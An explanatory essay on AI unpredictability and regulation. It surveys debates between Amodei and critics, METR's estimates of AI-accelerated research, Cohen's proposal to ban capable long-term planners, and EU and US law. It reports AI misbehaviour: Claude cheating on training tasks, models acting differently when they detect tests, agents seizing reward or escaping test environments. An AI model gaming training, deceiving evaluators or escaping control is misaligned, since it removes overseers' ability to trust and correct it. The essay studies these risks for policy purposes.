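In 2019 he concluded that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible but that people can still aim for "Safer AI". In 2020 he added that "Safer AI" is not good enough when humanity's existence is at stake. Amodei takes the opposite view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that people can never reduce the risks to exactly zero but can make them very small. Few technologies would meet a standard of zero risk. A proof that AI cannot meet it does not establish whether the chance of disaster is one in two or one in a billion, and the decision to build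 AI should depend on that chance.

### Amodei's middle position

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* makes a case for the danger of unpredictability that does not depend on a theorem. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with perhaps 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and much faster than a human. He thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, so the question is whether it would.

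Amodei argues that there is now ample evidence that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control. Developers have seen obsessions, flattery, laziness, deception, blackmail and cheating in them, among other things. He describes training as closer to growing something than to building it. He is replying to people who think an AI system would never turn on people, because companies train it to do what people ask and it has no more source for a murderous impulse than a robot vacuum cleaner does.

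Other people think advanced AI systems would inevitably seek power. In Amodei's account of their argument, a system learns during training that power helps with many tasks, then applies that lesson to the real world. He objects that this treats a vague argument about incentives as a proof. He says people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about these systems turn out to be wrong.

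He points to what he calls a hidden assumption, that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal by whatever means work. He takes Anthropic's research to suggest that models are psychologically much more complicated. They first learn from human writing, and absorb many humanlike characters, or personas, from it. He thinks later training mostly selects among these personas rather than giving the model a new goal.

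Amodei therefore rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. He accepts a weaker claim that he finds more robust. AI models develop many kinds of strange behaviour for many different reasons. Some of this behaviour will be destructive. Some will be coherent and persistent, increasingly so as companies train models for longer tasks. Behaviour that is coherent, persistent and destructive could threaten humanity if the system is capable enough, and Amodei writes that "we don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens".

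He gives several examples:

- A model has read many stories in which AIs rebel against humanity, and comes to expect that it will do the same.
- It takes a moral idea to an extreme and decides that exterminating humanity is justified because people eat animals or have driven some of them extinct.
- It concludes that it is playing a video game, which it can win only by defeating all the other players.
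- It develops a personality that we would call paranoid, violent or unstable in a human, and acts on it.

Amodei says that none of these is exactly power-seeking, and that a desire for power could itself come from a persona, just as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than whatever the mastermind is trying to achieve. The examples show that a machine can be dangerous without wanting power. They are weaker evidence that it could destroy humanity without taking power, because a machine that set out to exterminate people for any reason would first have to overcome their resistance.

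Amodei's most striking evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but gave it tasks on which cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and he says it then "decided it must be a 'bad person'" and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the training tasks. It is hard to imagine anyone predicting either the problem or the solution from first principles, although the researchers did find the problem and fix it.

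Critics say that such experiments practically trap a model into behaving badly. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training tasks. He also does not think testing before release is a reliable safeguard. During some of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. Another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe it was not being tested.

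Amodei nonetheless thought in January that humanity's odds were good. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution that explains the values it should have, in the hope that a stable character will carry over to situations nobody foresaw. Its researchers also work on interpretability, the study of the calculations inside the model. Amodei compares this to opening a watch that still keeps time and finding a part that is about to fail. If interpretability worked well enough, people could predict what a model would do in situations they cannot test, which he says they cannot do now.

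### What Amodei's critics say

In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Amodei attacks a straw man. He says the argument that AI would seek power does not depend on it having one narrow goal, because power is useful for almost any set of goals. He quotes Yudkowsky, who explains that a superintelligence wanting both paperclips and staples would behave just like one wanting only paperclips. Writers use a single goal to keep the example simple. Mowshowitz adds that a machine guided by virtues or rules might also conclude that it should gain power.

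This addresses only the number of goals, but Amodei also doubts that AI systems will pursue their goals relentlessly. Mowshowitz accepts that current models are psychologically complex, but he expects the complexity to fade as they become more capable because he sees it as a way of coping with limitations. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *On the Adolescence of Technology* similarly says that the single-minded pursuit of goals is a carefully argued conclusion, not a hidden assumption. That may be true, but the conclusion is about machines that do not exist yet. Amodei's evidence comes from existing models, which may be too weak to show what stronger ones will be like.

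Mowshowitz also finds Amodei's claim too modest. He writes that such systems could of course get out of control, and that if they do not, it will be because people acted wisely to prevent it. He quotes Harlan Stewart, another critic of the essay, who complains that AI companies reverse the burden of proof. Stewart thinks a company should have to show that its project will not destroy the world, instead of continuing until someone proves that it will.

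The burden of proof matters especially if unpredictability is the main danger, because then neither developers nor their opponents can prove their case. Unpredictability favours developers if they may go ahead until someone proves they shouldn't, but works against them if they must first show that a system is safe.

Mowshowitz's other main complaint is that Amodei's list of dangers treats the abilities of the country of geniuses as more or less fixed, when the country would very obviously use them to build better AI. Amodei did write that AI might be building its own successors within a year or two.

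### Why successors make prediction harder

People can test an existing model, but not the model it will design or the one that model will design in turn. Yampolskiy quotes Vinge's Principle, which MIRI's researchers use to describe this difficulty: an agent that designs a cleverer agent must approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. This applies to an AI building its successor as much as to the people who built the AI.

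The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, points out that if people have trouble controlling AI, an AI will have the same trouble controlling a more powerful one. An AI that understood this might refuse to build a successor. But it might also be overconfident, or its makers might order it to build one anyway.

A long chain of successors is worrying because even a small chance of losing a safety property in each generation adds up. Suppose the first model has some safety property, such as never resisting shutdown, and each new generation has a 95% chance of keeping it. The chance that ten new generations all keep it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The table gives the result for other numbers.

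| Chance that each generation keeps the property | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

To be 95% sure that the property survives ten generations, people would need to be about 99.5% sure that it survives each one. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured such a probability for a real AI system.

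The calculation assumes that the generations are independent, so that success in one doesn't change the odds of success in the next. This could be wrong in several ways. For example, suppose there is a 95% chance that the training method always preserves the property and a 5% chance that it loses it at once. Then the chance that the property survives ten generations is still 95%, because all the risk is in the first generation.

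The task might instead get harder as the systems become more capable. If the chance of passing on the property starts at 95% and falls by one percentage point with each generation, only about 37% of chains would keep it for ten generations. Or the models might become better at alignment research and pass on their values more reliably.

The calculation also assumes that nobody repairs a failure. If people caught and fixed four of every five failures before the next generation, the chance of an unrepaired failure would fall from 5% to 1% per generation, and the property would survive ten generations about 90% of the time. This is a strong reason to keep people involved. Speed also matters, because checks and repairs take time.

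### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best public evidence on that speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

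METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but this figure is quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to do well on benchmarks.

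*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's conclusions about the causes of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to roughly 1.8 times the old rate. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

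Outsiders cannot fully check any of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest to measure, and progress on messier work may be slower.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In a public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in a private version of the report, where it put its central estimate just below two and wrote that it might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

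In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but says that they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Its statement was therefore partly a forecast, whereas METR's estimate concerned past progress.

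These figures show that people have less time to study each model before a better one arrives, not that AI systems are becoming less predictable. If the pace has doubled, safety researchers would have to work twice as fast to examine each advance as thoroughly as before. AI may help them, but checking whether a model is safe is a much less well-specified task than those METR used to measure the improvement.

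### Questions that people may answer too late

Geoffrey Irving thinks some of the most important questions about AI will stay open until it is too late to act on the answers. He is chief scientist at the nonprofit Resolution and previously held the same post at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50%. He says the figure is imprecise and is meant to reflect how many fundamental disagreements about AI remain unresolved. He wants a pause in development now.

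Irving fears the same outcome as MIRI. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks a superintelligence would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning and coordination between agents. AI companies deliberately train for abilities very close to these. But his argument for acting now depends on how little people know, and someone who thinks takeover is unlikely could accept much of it.

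An unresolved question does not by itself justify a figure of 50%, because an even split depends on how many outcomes are listed. Each outcome gets half if the only possibilities are that everyone dies or everyone lives, but a third if the list also includes people surviving without power. Irving's number must therefore depend on his judgement of the particular questions, such as how AI systems will behave once they are more capable than the people supervising them.

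Irving explained that worry in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He expects a "phase shift" when AI goes from human level to superintelligence, and all the data companies have comes from before that shift. He and Amodei disagreed about this in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei thought a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew, but Irving was less confident that it would.

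His example is Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After they trained it on some poetry as well, it still answered factual questions without racism, but was "very happy to write incredibly horrible poetry about racism".

Sparrow was a weak model by today's standards, and Irving grants that better models may generalise better. AI also already surpasses people in many fields, so researchers can get some evidence about supervision beyond human level by studying how well people supervise it there. Irving replies that today's models are still worse than people in important respects. Studying an AI that is better than its supervisors at mathematics but worse at deception reveals little about one that is better at both.

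Developers can try again when an experiment produces a model less capable than they hoped, but they may not get another chance if it produces a superintelligence with bad aims. Trial and error is therefore a poor way to find out whether a method of control fails only above human level, even though it has worked very well for making AI more capable.

Irving leaves open that some things can be known in advance, and he thinks people might control systems cleverer than themselves by setting AIs to expose one another's tricks. He compares this to politics. As majority leader of the US Senate, Lyndon Johnson could choose when to call a vote, so he watched senators come and go and called it when he had the votes. An equally skilled opponent could have pointed out the trick, and the other senators could then have changed the rule, even if none of them would have thought of the trick themselves.

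Resolution plans to study such methods with mathematical models and small experiments that imitate the problems expected when AI exceeds human ability. Irving thinks negative results would also be valuable. If researchers showed that a training method breaks down when the AI is smarter than its supervisors, governments would have a reason to ban it before anyone tried it on a superintelligence.

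## The case that missing rules are the core danger

Irving's negative results would help only if some government had the power to ban a dangerous training method and used it. Some researchers think the lack of such rules is the core problem. On this view, companies could avoid a catastrophe by not building systems that nobody knows how to make safe, but they build them anyway because their rivals do and no law stops them.

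Four features of AI development support this view. Developers are racing one another, other people would bear most of the harm, the law changes more slowly than the technology, and Western developers do not have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

### Why companies take risks they fear

Suppose two companies would each like to spend six more months on safety before release. If both wait, neither loses customers, but a company that waits alone loses them to the other. Each company therefore does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does, even though they would both prefer to wait together. A rule binding both companies would let them wait without losing customers to each other.

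A company without rivals might still take too much risk. For example, it might expect to earn $10 billion from a model whose release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The expected damage is $100 billion, ten times the profit. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it would still expect to profit from the release.

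Courts usually correct this by making companies pay for the harm they do. That works badly when the damage far exceeds what the company owns, and it can't work if nobody survives to sue. Rules against the worst outcomes therefore have to take effect before any harm is done.

Current and former OpenAI employees made the same complaint in an open letter of June 2024, quoted in an analysis for the California Assembly. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should have to show that their plans keep risks acceptable. It also calls for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

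Yudkowsky and Soares add that the people in charge each expect someone else to solve the problem. In their book's online supplement *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, they report that policymakers in Washington often think the companies have their systems under control, while people at the companies often expect regulation to fix things. They cite Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but argued that people would be more likely to rally against a higher risk.

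There is a case for seeing missing rules as the root of the danger rather than one cause among several. If governments enforced a complete ban on dangerous systems, it would prevent disaster even if alignment research never advanced. Without rules, solving alignment might not be enough. Companies would probably adopt a solution that had no drawbacks, but a safe design that made models slower or less capable could lose out to dangerous ones.

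### When a test cannot justify a licence

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short paper in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), draws the clearest link between unpredictability and law. Michael Cohen is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. His co-authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

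Their proposal concerns *long-term planning agents*, which the paper defines as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when they expect it to do more for a given goal over a long time. Cohen's main example, in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a numerical reward.

People deliver that reward and can withhold it. An agent that only maximises reward would do better by seizing control of the reward than by earning it, and it would then need to stop people from taking control back. Cohen expects such an agent to do so if it is sufficiently advanced and has the chance. He grants that some long-term planners would be harmless, or even "magnificent", but says nobody knows how to build those reliably.

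A regulator would therefore want to know whether a particular agent would escape human control if it had the chance. Giving the agent a real chance is dangerous because it might escape. A fake chance works as a test only if the agent does not notice, because otherwise it could behave well until its release, as MIRI also warns. Cohen thinks researchers might fool weaker agents for years and write hundreds of papers on how well the method works. That evidence would become irrelevant once an agent could tell that the chance was fake.

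This undermines the usual basis for a licence. A medicine regulator can approve a drug after good trial results because a drug cannot detect a trial and act differently in it. A good result from a capable planner might mean that the agent is safe or that it is pretending to be. A bad result is still informative, so tests could keep some dangerous agents off the market, but they could not show that any agent was safe enough to license.

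Cohen and colleagues conclude that "developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planners, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them. The ban would cover building as well as selling, because an agent might escape during testing.

Legislators would write the definition into law. Regulators would list the abilities an agent needs to escape human control and estimate how much computing power and what kind of training could produce them. Developers would have to report relevant work, and nobody could build a planner above the limit. Cohen calls computing power a crude measure, but it has one advantage over tests of ability because an agent cannot hide how much its makers used.

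The law would still allow systems below the limit and systems that only imitate people, which Cohen does not expect to pursue radically superhuman goals. He accepts that the law would also stop some harmless systems. Regulators could relax it as the science improved.

Cohen has also designed agents that should have less incentive to escape. In one design, an agent works in a sealed room with one person and is designed to maximize only its reward during the current session. Opening the door ends the session, so the agent cannot increase that reward by affecting the outside world. The person then leaves with whatever they have learned. But such an agent cannot deal quickly with the rest of the economy.

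In the abstract of his March 2026 talk, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen lists several solutions of this type and notes that they all appear to make a system less capable. He concludes that countries will need to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom.

Regulators may find it hard to decide which systems the ban covers. Cohen described the language models of 2024 as an "unholy hybrid", because they got most of their strength from imitating human text but had also gone through some reinforcement learning. A company could say it had designed its agent to be helpful and not to pursue a long-term goal. The case against testing also depends on behaviour being the only evidence. If interpretability research let inspectors read an agent's aims directly, which nobody can yet do reliably, a regulator could base a licence on those aims.

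### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act does not go nearly as far as Cohen wants, but it puts duties on the makers of powerful general-purpose models. Osogami (2025) explains in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that the Act presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Makers of such models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not mention human extinction, but Osogami thinks extinction could fall under it.

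The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can open investigations, and a company that breaks the rules may be fined up to 3% of its annual sales. For a company with $50 billion in sales, that is at most $1.5 billion, which may not deter it if it expects a lead over its rivals to be worth more. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, and losing those customers could cost a company much more than the fine.

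In summer 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments, and the incidents have become the first test of these powers. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

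Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can bring a case, because the Act exempts research and the models escaped during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The dispute exposes a weakness in rules built around products. Unlike a faulty toaster, an agent with internet access can hurt the public before anyone sells it, while it is still an experiment.

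### What American law covers

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, replaced a stronger bill he had vetoed a year earlier. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), its four main duties require certain developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework, post a report before offering a new model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report serious safety incidents. None of these duties requires a developer to get permission.

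*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of harm above a certain size. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the developer's work on the model must threaten to cause more than $1 billion in damage or contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people".

The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

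- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's legislators did not make takeover part of their definition of catastrophe. If a model helped a terrorist make a nerve agent that injured sixty people, the harm would count even though the model never left human control. A model that copied itself onto thousands of computers and hurt nobody would do too little harm to count. However, the legislators' threshold of 50 people is far below the mass deaths that most writers on AI catastrophe have in mind.

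Because the law covers only "foreseeable" risks, a developer has a clear duty to assess a danger that its staff can imagine, such as help with bioweapons, but not one that nobody has thought of. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that a version of New York's bill was narrower still, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. If unpredictability is the core danger, these laws are weakest against the most serious risks. However, SB 53's definition expressly covers developing and storing a model as well as deploying it, so it avoids part of the European argument about research.

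New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the final version largely follows California's law. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the heaviest duties fall on the largest developers, who must publish and follow safety frameworks. The state's financial regulator will write and enforce detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In principle, a regulator with the power to write rules can respond to a new danger faster than a legislature can.

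The federal government has mostly pushed the other way. President Trump revoked his predecessor's 2023 order on AI safety, and in December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that he wanted to avoid "50 discordant" state standards. Another law firm's client note, Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), warned that the Department of Justice might challenge the RAISE Act.

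Some legislators want much stricter rules. In September 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and a British member of parliament introduced a similar one. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes bipartisan legislation that raised the possibility that the government could shut down dangerous AI systems. No country has yet explicitly banned superintelligence.

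Nonprofits including Public Citizen also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, and their evidence includes the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Nobody wrote those laws with superintelligence in mind, so the judge would have to use them to decide a question that legislatures have so far left open.

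### Whether rules would be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that governments must act but doubt that governments will do so in time. In August 2025 they saw nothing close to a serious response. They also fear that officials will misunderstand the problem and protect AI from "overregulation" as if it were any other technology. In their view, a weak law is almost as bad as none, because making companies publish safety plans would not stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

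MIRI wants an international halt instead. Its researchers envisage an agreement under which countries would cap the computing power used in training, track the specialised chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Parties that do not trust one another could check compliance by inspecting the chips. Supporters admit that the political will does not exist yet, and that better training methods could make the caps less effective.

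Caps on computing power can quickly become ineffective. Suppose better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 calculations today would need about 10^25 in two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would then apply to more and more companies and universities.

Osogami also points out that a limit on training does not measure the computing agents do while working on a problem, which increasingly accounts for their abilities. He proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take without human approval. If people know from experience that 99 actions in a row carry very little risk, they can allow 100, and later 101. The limit is easy to measure and can be applied without a theory of the agent's goals. But small increases in risk can add up over thousands of extensions, and Osogami acknowledges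 that an agent might behave well until a date it has chosen in advance.

Lawyers worry more generally about writing rules for conduct nobody can foresee. Reed, Austria and colleagues point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that regulation normally assumes a company can predict and control the risks of what it does. Both assumptions are weaker when a user sets an agent's goal but not its method. Knowledge is also divided, because the developer knows a model's flaws but not how customers will use it, while a bank using the model knows its own business but may never hear of the flaws.

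Simply treating the agent as an employee or a machine does not solve this, because responsibility for either often depends on what people could have foreseen. Reed and colleagues want regulators to bring developers and other suppliers into the system and to take a more active role, since checking afterwards what went wrong does little to manage agents that act quickly.

The objection is strong against rules that list forbidden actions, but legislators have other options. In many countries, people who keep tigers are liable if the animals maul someone, however careful they were, and legislators don't need to predict who will be mauled. Governments can also ban private tigers or require strong cages. Similarly, legislators could require secure test environments, make developers liable for any escape, or forbid certain systems altogether, without knowing what an escaped agent would do. Requiring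 test environments helps only to the extent that they contain the agent, and liability again fails when the damages exceed what the company can pay.

Stronger rules would also face legal obstacles. An American agency that had to approve each new model would be subject to the usual limits on agency rulemaking. Classifying dangerous research as secret could violate free-speech law, which makes it very hard for the government to block publication in advance.

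International law may already require states to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, derive this duty from the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against serious and irreversible harm. They argue that existing rules address narrower problems such as privacy and consumer safety. The EU's code of practice partly fills that gap because it covers loss of control. A legal duty would give campaigners an argument, but it would not give anyone the means to make the United States or China comply.

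### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject most of the restrictions above. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish progress in AI methods from developing useful products and from getting people to adopt those products. They expect adoption to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so people would have time to learn from failures, as they did with earlier technologies.

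They also separate intelligence from power, and they expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. A very capable system can do only what people and institutions allow, and engineers already have many ways to limit machines, such as restricted permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs. On this view, a takeover would require people to hand over power carelessly, and the remedy is to stop them from doing that.

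Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting who may build powerful AI could make society more fragile. Restrictions would concentrate the technology in a few companies, so a flaw in one model could affect everyone at once. They would also become harder to enforce as training became cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, a model asked to write a marketing email cannot detect whether the sender is a fraudster, so they would put the defence in email filters and browsers. They support transparency and incident reporting, partly because these measures reduce uncertainty however AI develops.

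The argument depends heavily on harm arriving slowly, or in amounts that people can survive and learn from. The escapes in summer 2026 weaken it somewhat, since the agents did damage before any customer had adopted them. They also partly support it, because the damage was limited and institutions are now responding. A first disaster too large to recover from is a harder case for the argument, and past experience with electricity or the internet is of little help in judging it.

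Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed the disagreement. In November 2025 they published a list of points on which they agreed with several people who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems arrived, but that very strong AI built and deployed in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret acceleration of AI research.

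In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, Arkoudas objects more broadly to regulating AI as such. Governments regulate the software in aircraft and nuclear plants through the agencies for those industries, and nobody thinks a student's noughts-and-crosses program needs regulating. He would regulate AI in the same way, according to the harm it does, just as the law punishes stabbing but lets people make knives. This works well for medical software or credit scoring, but an agent that escapes from a laboratory may not belong to any regulated industry, and unlike a knife, it could choose whom to harm.

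In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) tries to show mathematically that restricting what an agent may do can work even if the agent is extremely intelligent. In Luuk's model, an agent makes progress by testing ideas. It picks the best available idea with probability β, which stands for its intelligence, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are useful, its chance of choosing a useful one is β + (1 − β)r.

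When useful ideas are very rare, an agent with β = 0.9 progresses at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1. In a simulated digital environment with no safeguards, the higher-β agent finished 8.6 times as fast. When some steps required slow outside approval, it finished only 2.8 times as fast, because its cleverness did not shorten the wait for approval.

The ceiling of nine comes from the numbers Luuk chose for the two agents, so it does not measure how far a real superintelligence could outpace people. The simulated agents also cannot forge an approval or find a way around it, which is what people fear a superintelligence would do. The useful result is that an approval step, if developers can make it secure, slows a brilliant agent proportionally more than a mediocre one.

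### What each camp asks for

The demands differ mainly in what a developer may do while people remain unsure whether a system is safe.

| Demand | Holder | What developers could do meanwhile | What must go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt | MIRI | Use existing systems, but not build towards superintelligence | The major powers join, verify compliance and act before better methods defeat the limits |
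| Licensing, with a ban where no valid test exists | Cohen and colleagues | Build systems below a set level of capability | Regulators put the limit in the right place and keep it there |
| Transparency with a slowdown | Amodei | Keep building at a limited pace, with outside evaluators inside the company | Evaluators find problems, and someone acts on their findings in time |
| Resilience | Narayanan and Kapoor | Keep building and releasing, within rules for particular uses | Harm comes slowly enough for society to adapt |

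Transparency has the widest support because each camp can use it for its own purpose. Cohen thinks it could help while stricter laws remain out of reach. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes 23 measures on automated AI research, including public reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It chose them partly to minimize any delay to the spread of existing AI. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a policy article in *Science*, describes the evidence on loss of control as partial and suggests that policymakers look for ways to produce more evidence.

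The agreement would probably break down if the new evidence were inconclusive. Cohen considers uncertainty about a capable planner enough reason to forbid it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would want policies that work whichever side is right. Amodei's plan would give evaluators more time, but if the waiting period ended and they still could not tell whether a model was safe, somebody would have to decide whether the company could proceed.

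## Catastrophes that would need no takeover

AI could cause a catastrophe without taking over the world. For example, terrorists could design a deadly virus with the help of a model that was only following their instructions. California's SB 53 already covers much smaller cases of this kind. It is harder to say whether anything short of a takeover could cause an existential catastrophe, from which humanity would never recover.

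Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort the dangers by their source: malicious use, races between companies or armies, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs. Only the rogue AIs closely resemble the classic takeover. Dividing the rest a little further gives five routes to catastrophe:

- People deliberately use AI to cause mass harm.
- A system that society depends on fails by accident.
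- Several AIs or companies interact and cause harm, although none of them is at fault.
- A small group of people uses AI to seize power.
- People slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government.

### Deliberate misuse

In March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, but it lacked the means.

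To start a pandemic, an attacker must know how to make a germ more deadly or contagious, obtain the genetic material, grow the organism and release it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skills and access to create new pathogens. They add that the price of made-to-order genes halves about every 15 months, a rate that would cut it to a sixteenth in five years. An AI that could coach beginners through the work would greatly increase the number of capable people. If one capable person in a million wanted to start a pandemic, an increase from 30,000 capable people to three million would raise the expected number of attackers from 0.03 to three.

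The disease would then spread on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its discovery.

This argument assumes that lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, but a beginner with perfect instructions might still fail in the laboratory. AI could also help defenders develop vaccines. Chin (2025) wrote in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that there were not yet any credible claims that AI models had suggested previously unknown ways to make bioweapons. Models have improved a great deal since then, and an attacker could also use a known method.

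A cyberattack would kill people by cutting off things they depend on. Attackers could use AI to find weaknesses in many electricity networks and shut the networks down at the same time. Water pumps, payment systems and refrigerated warehouses would stop, and hospitals would run short of fuel for their generators. The death toll would depend mostly on how long repairs took. People can get through a few days without power, but months without it across a continent could kill millions.

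### Accidents in systems that society depends on

Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in a complex system with little slack between its parts, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, even if every part seems to work as intended.

For example, suppose ten power lines share a load equally and each runs at 80% of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine rise to 89%. A second failure takes the remaining eight to 100%. A third pushes the last seven to 114%, and they all fail.

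AI could make such accidents worse because many institutions may rely on the same model. Three independent safety checks that each fail 1% of the time will all fail in one case in a million. If all three use the same model, and its flaws cause the failures, they might all fail in one case in a hundred.

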